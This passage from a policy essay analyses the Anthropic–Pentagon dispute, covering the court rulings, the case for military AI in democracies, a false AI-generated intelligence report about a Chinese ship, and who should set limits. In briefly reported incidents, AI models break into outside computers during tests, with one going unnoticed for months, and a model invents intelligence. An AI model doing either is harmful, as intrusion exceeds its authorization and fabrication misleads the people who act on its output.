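The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and cited Michael's complaint that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The cases involved somewhat different actions, because Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which government lawyers conceded had no statutory basis. But both courts were considering the motives of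 the same officials in the same week.

Lin's ruling lets Anthropic sell to civilian agencies and do unrelated business with military contractors, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also objects to the uncertainty the decision creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

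The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they do show that the court's judges are willing to reverse such rulings.

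The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October. However, Lin cited news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

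### The case for supplying democracies

Amodei gave the military version of the companies' argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they support the coalition's aims. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

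The argument for military contracts combines the familiar premise that authoritarian rivals will build AI anyway with the claim that AI will determine who wins wars. If both are true, a democracy without military AI could lose to an enemy that has it, however carefully it regulates AI at home. For example, an air base facing thousands of cheap drones might need software that reacts faster than any human crew. A developer that believed this and refused all military work would leave its own country's defence to less careful suppliers.

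The case for arming democracies with AI is meant to protect free societies, so it cannot justify giving a democratic government the means to spy on its whole population. Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance follows directly from this case. Its ban on autonomous weapons is less closely connected, because that ban depends on how reliable the models are and how much control soldiers keep.

It is much less clear how decisive current models are in war. The Pentagon valued Claude highly but planned to replace it in classified work within about seven months, which suggests that no single company's model was indispensable. The plan is little evidence of whether an army with no such models would be at a serious disadvantage.

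### Whether the companies contradict themselves

Many critics find it absurd that companies warn of catastrophe and then sell the technology to an army. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that the world is transfixed by whether rogue AI will end humanity, while few people seem to ask that question of the Pentagon. Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, made a similar complaint.

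Whether military contracts contradict the companies' warnings depends on what the companies were warning about. A campaigner who wanted a worldwide ban on advanced AI could not consistently take a Pentagon contract. But Amodei says that powerful AI is very dangerous in the wrong hands and that democracies should have it first, and he has never said that nobody should have it. Someone with that view can consistently arm a democracy, just as someone can fear nuclear weapons and still prefer that an ally have them rather than an enemy.

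The charge is stronger where the danger is loss of control, because a system nobody can control is dangerous whoever uses it. Anthropic's refusal to let Claude run lethal weapons is consistent with this worry. Its willingness to allow offensive cyber operations is harder to defend, since its own models have broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. Military hackers supervise their work closely, but so did the people who ran the tests, who still missed one incident for seven months.

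Google's record is more awkward. In 2018 it promised not to build weapons at all, and it later dropped the promise on the grounds that democracies should lead in AI. A company can change its mind for good reasons, but democracies and authoritarian states were already competing over AI in 2018, and the argument that democracies should lead applied just as much then.

### What the two exclusions leave permitted

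Some critics think Anthropic received too much credit for a narrow refusal. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still permits a great deal of killing, as long as a person makes the final decision. Suppose a model picks 200 targets overnight and an officer approves each one in 30 seconds. The officer would spend 100 minutes on decisions that might once have taken a team several days, and nearly all the analysis would come from a model that nobody can fully explain. A rule about autonomy would treat these strikes the same as one the officer had planned alone.

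The surveillance ban also has an obvious gap, since it protects only Americans. Anthropic argued that AI makes surveillance dangerous in ways the law does not yet address. This is equally true for people in Caracas or Tehran, whom American law protects even less. A government may reasonably treat foreign intelligence differently from spying on its own voters, who need privacy to organise against it. But protecting democracy at home does little for foreigners who might be harmed by a mistaken identification.

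Anthropic can reply that these two limits were only what remained after a negotiation, and that it lost a customer over them. Hegseth also would not accept them in a contract. The limits are still narrow compared with Anthropic's general warnings, and it is inaccurate to say that the company "refused to let the military use its AI for war."

### The report about a Chinese ship

Military AI can go wrong even without autonomy or domestic surveillance, as one incident shows. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, according to four sources mentioned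 in Slashdot's summary of the story, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* called the report "entirely false".

Citing CNN, Biddle adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command used a large language model to generate the report. He goes beyond the evidence when he writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, as does his headline, which says that AI "almost started" a war. The sources described plans to stop a ship. Those plans might have failed at several later points, China might have protested without fighting, and most confrontations between nuclear powers end well short of war. The sources are also anonymous, although four is a fair number for a story about classified work.

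Even on a cautious reading, armed men forcibly boarding a Chinese ship over an invented cargo would have been a serious crisis between two nuclear powers. People were in charge throughout, from the analyst who asked for the report to the officers who read it and acted on it. A rule that a human must make the final decision would not have prevented the mistake, because the humans relied on what the model had written. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions would have applied, whichever company supplied the model, and Anthropic's terms expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence.

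Biddle treats the incident as a reason to worry less about rogue AI and more about armies. But a model that invents a nuclear shipment is also unreliable in a way its developers did not intend, so the incident supports part of what the companies have been saying. It counts against them mainly because they were selling such models to intelligence analysts at the same time.

### Whether military demand speeds up the race

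Military contracts might also accelerate the competition that the companies say they want to slow, but they are too small to determine how fast a company trains its next model. A contract worth at most $200 million over two years equals no more than 0.04 percent of the $500 billion in computing deals that Nathan Calvin attributed to Anthropic.

The military creates much more demand indirectly, through its suppliers, than through its own contracts. When it adopts a technology, its suppliers often need compatible tools, and so do their suppliers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", partly because Pentagon contractors would stop using Claude.

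The political effect of military contracts may matter more than the revenue, although nobody has measured it. Once commanders depend on frontier models, an agreement to slow development would require them to give up some of the advantage they expect over China. Chinese officials who read about "warfighting" prototypes have a reason to speed up their own military AI, and American officials can then cite the Chinese programmes to justify their own. A company that wants a pact with China should expect its military sales to make the negotiations harder. Refusing the sales would help only if other companies also refused, which they did not do in 2026.

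The Pentagon's search for a replacement resembles George's choice about the weapons laboratory more closely than the founding of Anthropic does. The Pentagon had roughly one opening for a main supplier of classified AI, and when Anthropic gave it up, others were ready to take it. Anthropic's refusal therefore probably did little to slow the military's use of AI, but it made the terms of that use public, which a quiet compromise would not have done.

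### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Although the language was intemperate, the objection is serious, because voters can remove a president but have no say over the chief executive of an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the same case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

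The best evidence for this objection is an offer that Anthropic may have meant as a concession. According to Michael, its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibition. An exception that only the supplier can grant is more troublesome than a flat ban, which a commander can plan around, because it requires calling an executive during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

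But a supplier that sets conditions is not commanding anyone. The Pentagon could have bought a different model, and nobody in the litigation disputed its right to do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Elected officials keep full control over how the country fights if they dislike a company's terms and buy from somebody else. They would have less claim to democratic authority if they forced a company to supply something it considered dangerous, without asking Congress to pass a law.

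Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves open what the law should be. Congress could decide how far the military may use AI to watch Americans and when a weapon may choose its own targets. Such a law would bind Hegseth and his successors, and it would cover OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. A limit in a company's contract is a poor substitute because the company can drop it at the next negotiation, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the public may never find out.

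### Evidence that an armed force is the right hands

The companies' case is consistent only if democratic armed forces are safer users of frontier AI than the alternatives. The companies have offered little evidence for this factual claim other than that the United States holds elections.

Respect for legal limits, especially inconvenient ones, would be good evidence, but the record of this dispute is mixed. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less drastic measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and Lin found that none of them did this. The Pentagon's rules also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. An official who skips required steps in a procurement dispute may be more careful about surveillance or killing,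 but a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" has to rely on officials to follow the law.

Anthropic sued the US government during a war, a judge blocked the President's order within a month, and the government did not ask for an emergency stay of that ruling. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. A Chinese company that refused the People's Liberation Army could not expect similar legal protection or support. These protections are a real reason to prefer American control of the technology to Chinese control. They are less reassuring to Americans who fear domestic surveillance, for whom the relevant comparison is between an American military with the technology and one without it.

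Evidence of reliability should come from tests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before using it in operations, with prompts that imitate real tasks. To judge whether this is enough, outsiders would need to know how often the models invent facts in intelligence reports, how often analysts notice, and what happens to a model that fails. The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, from anonymous sources. People would have much better grounds for trusting an armed force if it published its serious AI mistakes, as aviation authorities publish the causes of crashes.

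Someone also has to be able to check whether the military follows the limits. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, and a military has good reasons to hide its operations from a supplier. Inspectors with security clearances could examine the prompts and report to Congress, which would solve that problem without giving a company any part in military decisions.

This evidence cannot be about the character of the people in charge, because a developer cannot know who will command an army in five years. The developer can, however, find out what laws and inspections will bind that person. Anthropic began offering Claude to the military while Joe Biden was president. Fifteen months later, his successor was calling its employees "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatening the company with criminal consequences.
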